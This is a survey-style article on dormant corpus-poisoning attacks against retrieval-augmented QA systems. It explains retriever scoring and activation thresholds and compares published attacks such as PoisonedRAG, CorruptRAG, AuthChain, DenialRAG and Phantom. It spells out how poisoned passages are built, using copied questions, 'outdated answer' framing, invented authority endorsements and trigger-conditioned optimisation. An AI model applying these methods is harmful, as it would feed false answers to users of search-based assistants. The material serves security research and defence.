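# Query-Conditioned Dormant Poisoning in Retrieval Corpora

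## What is a dormant poisoned document?

Query-conditioned dormant poisoning is an attack on question-answering systems that search a collection of documents before they answer. The attacker adds a document to the collection. The search returns this document for a chosen set of questions, and it can change the answers to them. The search does not return it for other questions, so it has no effect on those answers.

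Systems of this kind use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A retriever scores the documents in the collection, or corpus, against the user's query and returns the best k. A language model, called the generator, then writes the answer from the query and those documents. A team at Facebook AI Research introduced the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) and showed that replacing the document collection updates the system's knowledge without retraining the model. Corpus poisoning exploits this by adding or altering documents to change what a system retrieves or answers.

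Suppose a company's staff use an assistant that searches the internal wiki. When an employee asks for the hotel limit on a trip to Lisbon, the retriever returns three pages and the generator answers from them. If someone with an editing account has added a page with a false limit for Lisbon, the employee may get the wrong figure. Colleagues who ask about Madrid still get the right one, and a person who tests the assistant with twenty stock questions before launch will probably get correct answers too.

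Retrieval systems often work with units smaller than a page. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual workflow. Software splits each document into chunks and indexes them, the retriever makes a first selection, and a second model, the reranker, reorders that selection before the generator receives it. A single paragraph inserted into a long, otherwise harmless page can therefore act as a separate "document".

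### How a retriever scores a document

A lexical retriever scores shared words, usually with the BM25 formula. Lù (2024), in *BM25S*, gives the version that the search library Lucene uses:

$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\ln\left(1+\frac{N-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}\right)\cdot\frac{f_{t,d}}{f_{t,d}+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{L}\right)}$$

The sum runs over the words t in the query q. N is the number of documents in the corpus, and n_t is the number that contain t. f_{t,d} is the number of times t occurs in document d, |d| is the length of d, and L is the average document length. k₁ and b are adjustable constants, and k₁ is unrelated to the k in "best k".

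The logarithm is the inverse document frequency, which gives rare words more weight. In a wiki of 1,000 pages, a word that occurs on 4 pages has a weight of 5.40 and a word on 100 pages has a weight of 2.30. The fraction contains the term frequency. It grows with every repetition of the word, but by less each time, an effect known as saturation. With k₁ at 1.2, on a page of average length, one mention gives 45% of the word's weight, three mentions give 71% and ten give 89%. No number of mentions gives the full weight, so repeating a word many times soon adds little to the score. The parameter b controls how much page length affects the score. At the common setting of 0.75, a single mention gives 57% of the weight on a page half the average length and 32% on a page twice the average. A word that is missing from the document adds nothing, however close the document is in meaning, and Bruch,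 Gai and Ingber (2022) point out in *An Analysis of Fusion Functions for Hybrid Retrieval* that even a slight typo can distort the score.

A dense retriever compares vectors instead. One neural network, the query encoder E_Q, turns the query into a list of numbers, and another, the document encoder E_D, does the same for every document in advance. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) made this two-encoder design popular. Its vectors have 768 numbers each, and the score is their inner product, as *Efficient Passage Retrieval with Hashing for Open-domain Question Answering* (2021) sets out:

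$$s(q,d)=\langle E_Q(q),E_D(d)\rangle$$

Training moves a question's vector towards those of passages that answer it and away from those of irrelevant ones. Many retrievers first scale both vectors to length one, which makes their inner product equal to their cosine similarity, so only the angle between them matters. *ProGRank* (2026) defines its score this way. A question about "the most I can spend on a room" can have a vector close to that of a page on hotel limits even if the two share no content words.

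Hybrid retrievers, which Mu and colleagues call the mainstream, run both searches and merge the results. One method takes a weighted sum of the scores, α times the dense score plus (1 − α) times the BM25 score. Unlike cosine scores, BM25 scores have no fixed upper limit, so the system first rescales each set to run from 0 to 1. *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (2026), an entry in a biomedical question-answering competition, gave BM25 a weight of 0.6. The other method, reciprocal rank fusion, ignores the scores and adds up 1/(60 + rank) for a document's rank in each list. The method's inventors found that 60 did best on average in their benchmarks, according to *Retrieval-Enhanced Named Entity Recognition* (2024). A document that ranks first in the dense list and fiftieth in the BM25 list gets 1/61 + 1/110 = 0.0255, which is less than the 0.0286 of a document that ranks tenth in both. Bruch and colleagues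 object that rank fusion discards useful information, because it ignores how far the first document's score is above the second's. This matters to an attacker who can push one of the two scores very high, since the size of the lead counts only when the scores themselves are added.

### The threshold

Whatever the scoring method, a planted document p reaches the generator on query q only if

$$s(q,p)>s_{(k)}(q)$$

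where s₍ₖ₎(q) is the score of the k-th best clean document for that query. For a single planted document, ties aside, this is the whole condition. With several it is necessary but no longer sufficient, since planted documents also take places from one another. In a hybrid retriever s stands for the merged score, computed with p already in the corpus, because its arrival shifts the ranks of the rest.

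The wiki shows how one page can pass the threshold for one question and miss it for a nearly identical one. In this example, the wiki has 1,000 pages, the pages in the table are all of average length, and a BM25 retriever with k₁ = 1.2 returns the top k = 3 pages. The word "hotel" occurs on 40 pages, "limit" on 100, and "Lisbon" and "Madrid" on 4 each. All pages outside the table score lower than the booking guide on both queries.

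| Page | Mentions of hotel / limit / Lisbon / Madrid | Score for "hotel limit Lisbon" | Score for "hotel limit Madrid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted page | 1 / 1 / 3 / 0 | 6.36 | 2.50 |
| Lisbon office guide | 1 / 0 / 4 / 0 | 5.62 | 1.46 |
| Madrid office guide | 1 / 0 / 0 / 4 | 1.46 | 5.62 |
| Travel policy | 4 / 3 / 0 / 0 | 4.11 | 4.11 |
| Expenses FAQ | 2 / 2 / 0 / 0 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
| Booking guide | 3 / 1 / 0 / 0 | 3.34 | 3.34 |

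The third-best clean page scores 3.44 on both queries. The planted page scores well above that and ranks first when the query names Lisbon, but falls almost a point short of it when the query names Madrid. The name "Lisbon" alone adds 3.86 to the planted page's score.

The threshold depends on the corpus as much as on the attack. Three honest pages on Lisbon hotel limits, each scoring above 6.36, would keep the planted page out even if nobody had noticed it. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) reports a similar effect from a test that planted one document for each of 3,452 questions and varied the size of the corpus. As the corpus grew, more clean documents competed for the top ten places, so the planted documents reached the top ten less often overall, and the share of successful attacks also declined.

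### Dormancy

The activation condition of a poisoned document is the set of queries for which the attacker wants the retriever to return it. If a particular word, phrase or string in the query satisfies the condition, it is called the trigger. The document is dormant if the retriever does not return it for any other query. Because the retriever only compares scores, its results can differ from what the attacker intended. It may return the document for a query outside the condition, which is called false activation, or fail to return it for a query inside the condition, which is called missed activation.

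Both happen easily in the wiki. Suppose the attacker cares only about hotel limits in Lisbon, and an employee asks about parking at the Lisbon office. The planted page scores 3.86 for the word "Lisbon", while a page that mentions parking four times scores 2.99 if 20 pages contain that word. The planted page will very probably be among the three results, where the employee may notice that it is out of place. Another employee asks for the "hotel limit Portugal". The planted page never uses the word "Portugal", so it scores 2.50 and is not retrieved, although the attacker wanted to reach this kind of traveller. If the attacker had targeted every question containing "Lisbon", the first case would have been a success and the second would not have counted as a failure. The error rates depend on which queries the attacker intended to target, so a paper can report them properly only if it defines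 that set clearly.

Every document, though, is left out of the results for most queries. A retriever that returns k documents out of N for each query returns the average document for a fraction k/N of queries, whatever its scoring method. That is 0.3% in the wiki, and about two queries in a million in a corpus of 2.7 million texts with k = 5. Information-retrieval researchers call the measure of this retrievability. In the simple form given by *From Topology to Retrieval* (2025), it is the number of queries in a test set for which a document reaches the top results. The distribution is lopsided. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) describes "hubs" that are returned for far more queries than the average and "anti-hubs" that are hardly ever returned. It gives the expected rate as 2 to 5% of queries for a normal document and 20 to 50% or more for a hub. An average of 2 to 5% is possible only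 where k is a few percent of the collection, so these figures assume a small collection. By any such count, the wiki's page on fire drills is as dormant as the planted page.

Dormancy is therefore informative about an attack only if the attacker designed for it or gains from it. In the wiki example, the attacker clearly gains, because the stock questions asked before launch don't bring the page up, and neither do colleagues who might correct it. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) attacks individually chosen questions, and its objective covers only the answers to those questions. It has no penalty for the document turning up elsewhere, so any dormancy is a by-product of targeting one narrow question in a large corpus rather than a design goal.

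*Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) made dormancy part of its definition of success, requiring that a planted document be retrieved for fewer than 30% of benign queries. Thornton argues that high retrieval on the target query and low retrieval elsewhere are conflicting goals when optimising a single document, and so splits the work between two. The split did not remove the conflict. Of 50 attacks on a corpus of 67,941 question-and-answer posts about computer security, 19 got both documents into the top five for the target query, and only three of those 19 also stayed dormant. On a sample of 2,000 Wikipedia articles, all 25 attacks reached their target query but none was dormant, with average retrieval on benign queries between 92 and 100%.

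Thornton's explanation is that security terms stand out in a general encyclopedia. A small sample of Wikipedia has few clean articles about authentication or databases, so the threshold set by the k-th best of them is low, and the planted pair clears it on any related question. The experiment calls for some caution because each scenario had only five benign queries, so one unwanted retrieval passes the 30% test and two fail it. Another reason for caution is that the formula Thornton prints for the first of the two documents rewards similarity to a benign query, which works against the dormancy that the test requires.

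### How wide the condition can be

Activation conditions run from a single question to everything anyone might ask.

| Activation condition | Queries inside it | In the wiki |
|---|---|---|
| One question | A chosen question, with its close rewordings | The hotel limit in Lisbon |
| A word | Every query that contains the word | Anything that mentions Lisbon |
| A topic | Queries on a subject, however phrased | Travel expenses |
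| An attacker-chosen string | Any query to which someone has attached the string | A code that no employee would type by chance |
| All queries | Everything | Any question at all |

PoisonedRAG belongs in the first row. Phantom, which targets every query that contains a chosen word, belongs in the second; it is one of the attacks that Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Under the first three conditions, innocent users activate the document during ordinary work. An artificial string is harder to place in the order. The condition is very broad in theory, since someone could add the string to any question, but it may cover none of the questions that staff actually type. The attacker then also needs a way to get the string into the query. A document in the last row is not dormant at all. Zou and colleagues describe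 an earlier attack of this type by Zhong and others, which used texts of random characters that retrievers return for questions indiscriminately.

Even when an attacker targets a single question, a poisoned document can be activated by a query that only partly matches it. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, took 162 long queries from SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and planted five documents for each that contained only some of the query's words. Two randomly chosen words, on average a fifth of the usable words, were enough to bring a planted document into a hybrid retriever's top ten for 39.5% of the queries. Four words were enough for 89.5%. An attacker can therefore reach a question after guessing its wording only roughly, but other questions containing the same words may also activate the document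 unintentionally.

Another of their experiments shows such spillover directly. They simultaneously planted five documents for every query in NFCorpus, a medical collection. With latent semantic analysis, an older way of turning text into vectors, planted documents took up an average of 7.2 of the top ten results. At most five of those could have been meant for the query being run, so at least two on average were false activations. Planted text made up 31% of the corpus in that test, far more than a stealthy attacker would risk.

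### Who can write, and what they know

The attacker has to get text into the corpus but can often do so without breaking in. *DenialRAG* (2026) lists Wikipedia edits and indexed web pages as public routes, and company wikis, shared documentation and third-party imports as private ones. Zou and colleagues cite an earlier estimate, which its makers considered conservative, that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. Some systems also store their past interactions and search them later. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, cites MINJA, an attack that adds records to an agent's memory by asking the agent questions, without write access. The survey's standard assumption is that the attacker can insert documents but cannot read or delete the others.

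An attacker's knowledge of the models is separate from their access to the corpus. A white-box attacker knows the parameters of the model under attack, and a black-box attacker does not. The same attacker can have white-box access to the retriever and black-box access to the generator, or the reverse. White-box access to a retriever is realistic because many companies use public ones. Zou and colleagues note that ChatRTX, a RAG product from NVIDIA, by default used a retriever that anyone could download.

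Papers define "black-box" and "white-box" attackers differently, so two success rates under the same label may describe quite different attackers. In the work of Zou and colleagues, a black-box attacker cannot query the retriever. In the survey by Tran and colleagues, a black-box attacker can query it and see the ranked results, which allows trial and error. The survey also lets a white-box attacker fine-tune or otherwise modify the model, whereas Zhang and colleagues let a white-box attacker read the retriever's parameters but not change them.

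The most important distinction here is whether the attacker can change a model. Tran and colleagues divide trigger-activated backdoor attacks on RAG into two groups. In test-time attacks, the attacker leaves every model unchanged and plants documents that the retriever returns only when the query contains the trigger. Phantom belongs to this group, as does AgentPoison, which targets the knowledge bases and memories of AI agents. In training-time attacks, the attacker trains the retriever, as in TrojanRAG, or the generator, as in BALD, to respond to the trigger. This creates a model backdoor, which is trigger-dependent behaviour stored in the model's parameters. The two kinds of attack can look identical from outside, because in both a query containing the trigger produces a bad answer. Deleting the planted documents ends a test-time attack but does not remove a model backdoor.

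The survey uses "corpus poisoning" only for attacks without a trigger. This is a difference in naming, since Phantom also adds documents to a corpus, and the retriever applies the same threshold to them.

### Retrieval and attack success

A document that passes the threshold reaches the generator, but it may not produce the answer the attacker wants. Zou and colleagues therefore split the attacker's task into two conditions. The retrieval condition is that the planted text must be among the k results for the target question. The generation condition is that the text must lead the generator to the attacker's chosen answer. These conditions can conflict. For example, a text identical to the question would meet the retrieval condition almost perfectly but would hardly meet the generation condition, because it asserts nothing.

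Each condition needs its own measure. The retrieval rate is the share of queries inside the activation condition for which the retriever returns the planted document, and the missed activation rate is the remainder. The false activation rate is the share of queries outside the condition for which the retriever returns the document. Sung and colleagues, who deliberately left out the generator, add two retrieval measures for corpora with many planted documents. Target exposure is the share of queries whose top ten results include a document planted for that query. Any-poison exposure also counts documents planted for other queries. The attack success rate covers both retrieval and generation, and is the share of target queries for which the final answer is what the attacker wanted.

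A harmless document can still have high exposure. When Sung and colleagues planted documents that contained only the query, BGE-small, a modern dense retriever, returned at least one of them in the top ten for every query in both of their datasets. Planted documents also do not always displace all the relevant ones. In a test on SciFact with their hybrid retriever, planted documents reached the top ten for every query, but for 54.7% of queries at least one genuinely relevant document was there as well. Retrieval measures cannot show what a generator does with such a mixture.

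Zhang and colleagues measured both retrieval and attack success. They scored retrieval with F1, which combines the share of retrieved texts that were planted with the share of planted texts that were retrieved. The black-box version of PoisonedRAG had an F1 of 0.96 and an attack success rate of 62% on Natural Questions, a set of real search questions. Zou and colleagues had reported 97% success for their black-box attack on the same dataset. Because retrieval was close to perfect in the later test, most of that gap must come from the generator or from how each team judged the answers. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the retriever returned AgentPoison's planted texts every time, but the attack never succeeded. On Natural Questions, also with perfect retrieval, it succeeded 99% of the time.

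The attack's success rate can vary widely with the choice of generator alone. Thornton gave five language models the same 15 poisoned contexts, so retrieval played no part. The attack succeeded on 46.7% of the contexts with GPT-5.3 and on 93.3% with Llama 4.

Attack success rate also doesn't measure dormancy, because it counts only target queries. A document could score 100% even if the retriever returned it for every question in the company, which would make it easy for employees to notice.

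## How does a poisoned text answer one chosen question?

PoisonedRAG, which Zou and colleagues published in 2024, is the usual starting point for attacks on single questions, and the later attacks in this section all build on it or use it as a baseline. The attacker picks M target questions and, for each question qᵢ, a wrong answer aᵢ. The task is then to find a set Γ of planted texts that solves

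$$\max_{\Gamma}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\left[\,G\big(q_i,\,R_k(q_i;\,D\cup\Gamma)\big)=a_i\,\right]$$

D is the clean corpus, R_k is the k texts the retriever returns once the planted texts are in the corpus, and G is the generator's answer. The bracket equals 1 if that answer is the one the attacker wanted and 0 otherwise, so the expression is the attack success rate on the target questions.

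The attacker cannot solve this problem directly, because they see neither the rest of the corpus nor the inside of the generator. Zou and colleagues approximate a solution by building each planted text separately to meet both the retrieval condition and the generation condition. Because these conditions can conflict, they build the text from two parts, S to get it retrieved and I to mislead the generator, and join them as P = S ⊕ I.

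### Building the two parts

The attacker creates I first, by giving a language model the question and the wrong answer and asking for a passage of about 30 words in which that answer is correct. The attacker then gives a model only this passage and asks it the question. If it doesn't give the wrong answer, the first model writes another passage, for up to 50 attempts. GPT-4 needed between 1.2 and 2.7 attempts on average, depending on the dataset. The attacker assumes that a passage that produces the wrong answer on its own will also influence the answer when other passages are present, and much of the later work is about cases where it doesn't.

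In the black-box version, S is the target question itself, because no other text is closer to the question and repeating it does not interfere with the claim that follows. In the company wiki, the planted page would open with the employee's question about the Lisbon hotel limit and then state the false figure.

A white-box attacker can search for something better:

$$S=\arg\max_{S'}\ \mathrm{Sim}\big(E_Q(q),\,E_D(S'\oplus I)\big)$$

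The search starts with the question and replaces its words one at a time using HotFlip, which uses the retriever's gradients to estimate which replacements will raise the score. This takes about 26 seconds per text and tends to leave S as a jumble of words. TextFooler, which only swaps in synonyms, keeps the text readable but takes more than twice as long.

### Results with five texts per question

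Zou and colleagues tested the attack on three question-answering datasets: Natural Questions (NQ), with a corpus of 2,681,468 texts; HotpotQA, with 5,233,329; and MS-MARCO, with 8,841,823. They used three dense retrievers and eight generators, including PaLM 2, GPT-4 and several LLaMA-2 and Vicuna models. They took 100 questions with short factual answers from each dataset. They planted five texts per question and set k to 5, so the planted texts could fill the generator's entire context.

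Zou and colleagues report a 90% success rate in their abstract. Across datasets and generators, the black-box version reached 88 to 99% and the white-box version 74 to 99%. Knowledge of the retriever improved retrieval but did not reliably improve the final result. Zou and colleagues suspect that HotFlip's replacements sometimes damage the meaning of the text, and that a plainly worded question at the top makes the generator more likely to use the text that follows. The black-box attack also worked on a chatbot that searched 21 million Wikipedia passages (94 to 100%), but was weaker against an agent that can run several searches before answering (52 to 72%).

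These figures count an attack as a success if the wanted answer appears anywhere in the generator's output, which can overcount successes. One planted passage said that *The Phantom of the Opera* had a different composer in an alternate universe. GPT-4 repeated the claim, mentioned the alternate universe, and then named the real composer, but the string match still scored this as a success. When Zou and colleagues read GPT-4's answers on NQ themselves, the black-box success rate fell from 97% to 92%.

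They also planted each part on its own, with PaLM 2 as the generator. With five planted texts and k = 5, the retrieval figure is the share of the planted texts that the retriever returned.

| Planted text | NQ: retrieved / success | HotpotQA: retrieved / success | MS-MARCO: retrieved / success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only (S) | 100% / 3% | 100% / 6% | 100% / 2% |
| Misleading passage only (I) | 48% / 69% | 99% / 100% | 36% / 57% |
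| Both | 96% / 97% | 100% / 99% | 89% / 91% |

A poisoned text containing only the copied question always reaches the generator but almost never changes the answer. On HotpotQA, the misleading passage can be retrieved without the copied question. Questions in that dataset combine facts about several named things, and a passage that answers one of these questions probably repeats enough of the names to be retrieved. On the other two datasets, retrieval depends mostly on the copied question, which becomes important when a user words the question differently.

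Success rates also depend heavily on how many of the retrieved texts are planted. Zou and colleagues varied this number from one to five, out of five retrieved texts. On NQ, the attack succeeded 48% of the time with one planted text, 76% with two, 84% with three, 90% with four and 100% with five. With one planted text, the results were similar on HotpotQA (54%) and MS-MARCO (44%). Increasing k, the number of texts retrieved, also lowers the success rate, because the additional texts are clean. With k at 50, when planted texts made up about a tenth of the context, the attack still succeeded on 41% of the HotpotQA questions.

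### One text against four

An attacker who can edit one page may not be able to plant five, and five near-copies of a question are easier to notice. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, also point out that five poisoned texts compete with few correct ones. For most of the 50 NQ questions they checked without any attack, fewer than three of the top five texts supported the correct answer. Their attack, CorruptRAG, is limited to one text per question. That text still opens with the question, so only the misleading part differs from the five-text attack.

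The CorruptRAG-AS variant fills in a fixed template that names the correct answer, describes it as outdated, and presents the wrong answer as the latest finding. This gives the generator a reason to discount the clean texts, however many there are. The attacker has to know the correct answer, but can usually get it by asking the system beforehand.

The template can fail when a user asks a related question instead of the chosen one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues give the example of asking what century we live in, where the correct answer is the 21st and the attacker wants the 19th. The AS text lists the question and both answers but never states what century it is. If a user asks whether we are living in the 19th century, the system still correctly answers no. In the second variant, CorruptRAG-AK, a language model rewrites the template into an ordinary claim that we live in the 19th century,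 which is also relevant to the yes-or-no question. The attacker checks that the rewritten text still produces the wrong answer, because the language model may correct the error while rewriting.

Across the three datasets and four GPT models, AS succeeded on 84 to 98% of the original questions and AK on 85 to 97%, while PoisonedRAG with a single text managed 52 to 83%. The retriever returned the planted text almost every time for all three, so the gap comes from the generator. Zhang, Chen and colleagues then added five texts with the correct answer for each question, enough to outnumber the planted text, and raised k to 10. Single-text PoisonedRAG, which only asserts a wrong answer, fell from 83% to 1% on HotpotQA and from 69% to 14% on NQ. CorruptRAG, which also describes the texts giving the correct answer as out of date, stayed between 72 and 81% on all three datasets.

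### Authority, denial and invented history

Chang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *One Shot Dominance*, present AuthChain, an attack that works without copying the question into the text. A language model first identifies what kind of answer the question needs, which things it mentions and how they are related. It then writes a passage that gives the wrong answer, and a second model checks that all those things and relations appear, sending the passage back if any are missing. Finally, the attack adds a recently dated endorsement from a suitable institution. The result reads like a normal reference text and is still retrieved for 91 to 98% of the questions.

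Averaged over six generators, AuthChain succeeded on 87.0% of HotpotQA questions, 81.5% on MS-MARCO and 77.8% on NQ. The evidence passage and the endorsement both matter, since on NQ the passage alone averaged about 62% and the endorsed text alone about 55%. Chang and colleagues also tested the endorsement on 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer from memory, with three correct documents in the context for every poisoned one. Poisoned documents succeeded 9% of the time on average when only the answer was altered, and 45% when the authority signals were added. For GPT-4o, the rate rose from 2.5% to 46.1%, so a model's knowledge of the right answer offers limited protection against a citation that looks official.

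DenialRAG, from 2026, plants a passage that explains why the correct answer is supposedly wrong. In one example, a television season has 23 episodes and the attacker wants the answer 24. The passage gives the count as 24 and attributes the figure of 23 to older summaries that treated a two-part finale as one episode. The passage has at most 100 words, follows a copy of the question, and ends by appealing to official records. CorruptRAG's texts also name the correct answer, but DenialRAG adds a specific reason for rejecting it. *DenialRAG* therefore overstates the difference a little when it presents naming the correct answer as a departure from earlier single-document attacks.

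Removing both the denial of the correct answer and its explanation lowered the attack's success rate by 17 percentage points on average over three datasets and four generators. Keeping a one-sentence denial and dropping only the explanation lowered it by about 3 points on NQ and HotpotQA and 7 on MS-MARCO. Most of the effect therefore comes from the denial itself rather than the explanation.

*DenialRAG* also compares five single-document attacks on eight generators, using only questions that the system answered correctly before the attack. Four of the generators are cheaper models (Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini), and the other four are what the paper calls frontier models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-flash).

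| Attack | What the text does with the correct answer | Cheaper models | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, one text | Leaves it out | 54.7% | 42.8% |
| AuthChain | Leaves it out and cites authorities for the wrong one | 73.9% | 49.3% |
| Direct injection | Pushes the wrong answer on the generator outright | 77.8% | 57.8% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | Calls it outdated | 76.5% | 64.7% |
| DenialRAG | Calls it a mistake and explains the mistake | 83.5% | 53.2% |

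DenialRAG is the strongest attack on the cheaper models, but its success rate falls the most on the others. The paper's explanation is that a capable model can check a claimed mistake against what it learned in training, but cannot use that knowledge to determine whether something has changed since. This fits the results for GPT-5.5, on which CorruptRAG-AK succeeded 69 to 91% of the time and DenialRAG 31 to 44%, though no experiment isolates the cause. The averages also hide large differences between neighbouring models. Direct injection worked on 91 to 99% of questions with GPT-5.2. DenialRAG did better against GPT-5.2 (69.3%) than against the older GPT-4o (52.3%), so newer models are not consistently safer.

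*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li et al., 2026) combines the themes of change and authority in a longer story. The poisoned text, of up to about 220 words, states the accepted answer, describes invented events that overturned it, and lists institutions that supposedly endorse the new one. In one example, newly catalogued studio contracts "correct" the cast list of a 1995 film. The attack succeeded 61 to 91% of the time across three datasets and four small generators, beating the best competing attack by up to 11 points, except for one tie.

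These margins deserve little weight. Lu and colleagues indexed only the clean passages relevant to their 100 target questions, between 115 and 127 for NQ and 200 for HotpotQA. With one planted document per question, nearly half of the NQ corpus was poison. Each figure comes from a single run, and the attacks may not have been tested on the same questions, as the team notes. The MS-MARCO results are more informative because they come from a corpus of 9,139 clean passages. There the retriever returned a ToxicRAG document for only 66% of questions, and the attack succeeded on 61 to 63%. For CorruptRAG-AK, the figures were 83% and 58 to 62%. ToxicRAG's story seems more persuasive to the generator but harder for the retriever to find, which is plausible because the attack is built without testing retrieval.

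### Blocking the answer

An attacker may want a question to go unanswered. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) gives the example of a business owner who wants to keep bad reviews out of an AI-written summary. The paper's attack plants a single "blocker" document for one query, and the system then replies that it lacks the information or that answering would be unsafe. Users see such refusals every day and cannot fact-check them, so this attack may attract less attention than a false answer.

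The blocker has two parts, like the poisoned text in PoisonedRAG, and the first is the query. To write the second, Shafran and colleagues use a trial-and-error search. They start from 50 meaningless tokens, replace one at a time, put each candidate into the corpus, ask the question, and keep the candidate whose response comes closest to the refusal they want. The search requires no knowledge of the retriever or the generator, and the resulting text contains no instruction that a filter could look for. But the search does require a great deal of access, because it may run for 1,000 rounds with 32 new candidates in each, or up to 32,000 edits and queries, although it can often stop early. The black-box attacker in PoisonedRAG, by contrast, never queries the system.

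Shafran and colleagues found that models with higher scores on existing safety measures tended to be easier to block. A model that readily refuses doubtful requests is also easier to manipulate into refusing a harmless one.

### Silence on other questions

CorruptRAG's objective has the same form as PoisonedRAG's, with no penalty for retrieval on other questions. The construction steps of AuthChain, DenialRAG, ToxicRAG and the blockers also account for only the target question, so dormancy is a by-product in all of these attacks.

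In a large corpus, a narrow target can be enough to keep a planted text dormant. Zou and colleagues put 1,000 non-target NQ questions to the poisoned system. The retriever returned a planted text for 0.3% of them in the black-box version and 0.9% in the white-box version, and the answer changed for 0% and 0.4% respectively. The retrieval rates are low but higher than chance. Each run had ten target questions and 50 planted texts, and 50 average documents in a corpus of that size would be retrieved for about 0.009% of queries. The black-box texts appeared some thirty times as often. One reason is that people's questions cluster on popular subjects. In a case that Zou and colleagues describe, a text planted for a question about the number of Death Stars in *Star Wars* was retrieved when someone asked how many seasons *The Clone Wars* has. This false activation was harmless because the text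 doesn't mention seasons.

The white-box rate may be higher because the default score in these tests was the inner product, which depends on the length of a document's vector as well as its direction. A search that maximises this score can lengthen the vector, and a longer vector can score higher on unrelated questions too. Under cosine similarity, which ignores length, the share of white-box texts retrieved for their targets dropped from 94% to 76% on MS-MARCO, while the black-box share rose slightly. These results are consistent with the explanation, but it remains a guess because Zou and colleagues did not measure false activation under cosine similarity.

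In a small corpus, planted texts are much more likely to be retrieved for questions they weren't written for. In Lu and colleagues' ToxicRAG test on NQ, 47% of the retrieved texts were planted, or 2.35 of every five. Only one had been written for the question being asked, so on average at least 1.35 were false activations.

Less is known about questions close to the target, where a false activation could do the most damage. Shafran and colleagues report that the retriever never returned their blockers for unrelated queries, which is the easy case. CorruptRAG-AK is meant to influence related questions, so wider reach is an improvement for this attack even though it makes the text less dormant. The evidence for that reach is the example about the century, since Zhang, Chen and colleagues measured success on the target questions and rewordings of them, not on a set of related questions. The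 papers on AuthChain and DenialRAG give no false-activation rate.

### Rewording the question

A poisoned text can fail to activate when the target question is reworded. Several teams tested this by having a language model paraphrase the target questions after the texts were in place. The table gives the success rate before and after paraphrasing. The AuthChain and DenialRAG rows are averages over six generators each, and the others come from a single generator.

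| Attack | NQ | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box, five texts | 97% → 87% | 99% → 93% | 91% → 79% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 97% → 91% | 98% → 95% | 92% → 74% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 95% → 90% | 97% → 96% | 96% → 79% |
| AuthChain | 77.8% → 75.5% | 87.0% → 88.7% | 81.5% → 78.5% |
| DenialRAG | 78.2% → 66.2% | 78.5% → 78.8% | 71.2% → 56.3% |

The effect of paraphrasing varies widely by dataset, and the earlier test of the separate parts suggests that attacks lose most where they depend on the question's exact wording. On HotpotQA, the retriever found PoisonedRAG's misleading passages without the copied question, and paraphrasing did not reduce retrieval. On MS-MARCO, it found only 36% of them without the copied question, and paraphrasing reduced the share of planted texts retrieved from 89% to 70%.

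AuthChain copies no wording from the question and loses little on any dataset. The lack of copying cannot fully explain this, because CorruptRAG-AK does copy the question and lost about as little in *DenialRAG*'s own tests. Both lost around 4 points on NQ and 6 or 7 on MS-MARCO, while DenialRAG lost 12 and 15.

Earlier conversation weakens the attack more than rewording does. Chang and colleagues placed three rounds of related dialogue before the target question and used GPT-3.5 as the generator. AuthChain's success rate fell from 90% to 61% on HotpotQA, from 74% to 54% on MS-MARCO and from 74% to 57% on NQ. They suspect that the dialogue supplied evidence for the correct answer. In the same setting, a single text in the style of PoisonedRAG succeeded on 16 to 27% of questions, far below its success rates when the user asks only the target question.

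## How can a document respond only to a chosen word or topic?

An attacker who targets a word instead of a specific question does not know what else the user will type. A planted wiki page aimed at "Lisbon" would have to appear for questions about hotels, parking and public holidays in Lisbon, and stay out of the results for the same questions about Madrid. Copying one question onto the page, as PoisonedRAG does, is not enough. Phantom, an attack that plants one document for a chosen word, searches for text that will be retrieved when a query contains that word and stay dormant otherwise.

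Phantom's triggers are words that people already use, such as brand and celebrity names, whereas AgentPoison needs the attacker to supply the trigger as well. A Phantom document has up to three parts. The opening is meant to get the document retrieved when the query contains the trigger. The optional middle part is a string of tokens, found by a separate search, that makes the generator more likely to obey the command at the end. That command might tell the generator to decline the question or speak badly of the brand.

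### Separating queries with the trigger from queries without it

The attacker collects n ordinary queries and makes a copy of each with the trigger t added. The search then looks for the text p that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(p)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s(q_i,p)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s(q_i\oplus t,\,p)$$

The score is the text's mean similarity to queries without the trigger minus its mean similarity to the same queries with the trigger. The more negative the score, the more the text favours queries with the trigger. The two queries in each pair differ only in the trigger, so the effect of their other content largely cancels out.

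To illustrate with invented numbers what the loss rewards, suppose the trigger is "Lisbon", the attacker has three pairs of queries, and a document needs a score above 0.60 to reach the top k for any query.

| Candidate text | Scores without "Lisbon" | Scores with "Lisbon" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 | 0.65, 0.70, 0.75 | 0.35 − 0.70 = −0.35 |
| B | 0.50, 0.62, 0.68 | 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.60 − 0.90 = −0.30 |
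| C | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 | 0.50, 0.55, 0.57 | 0.10 − 0.54 = −0.44 |

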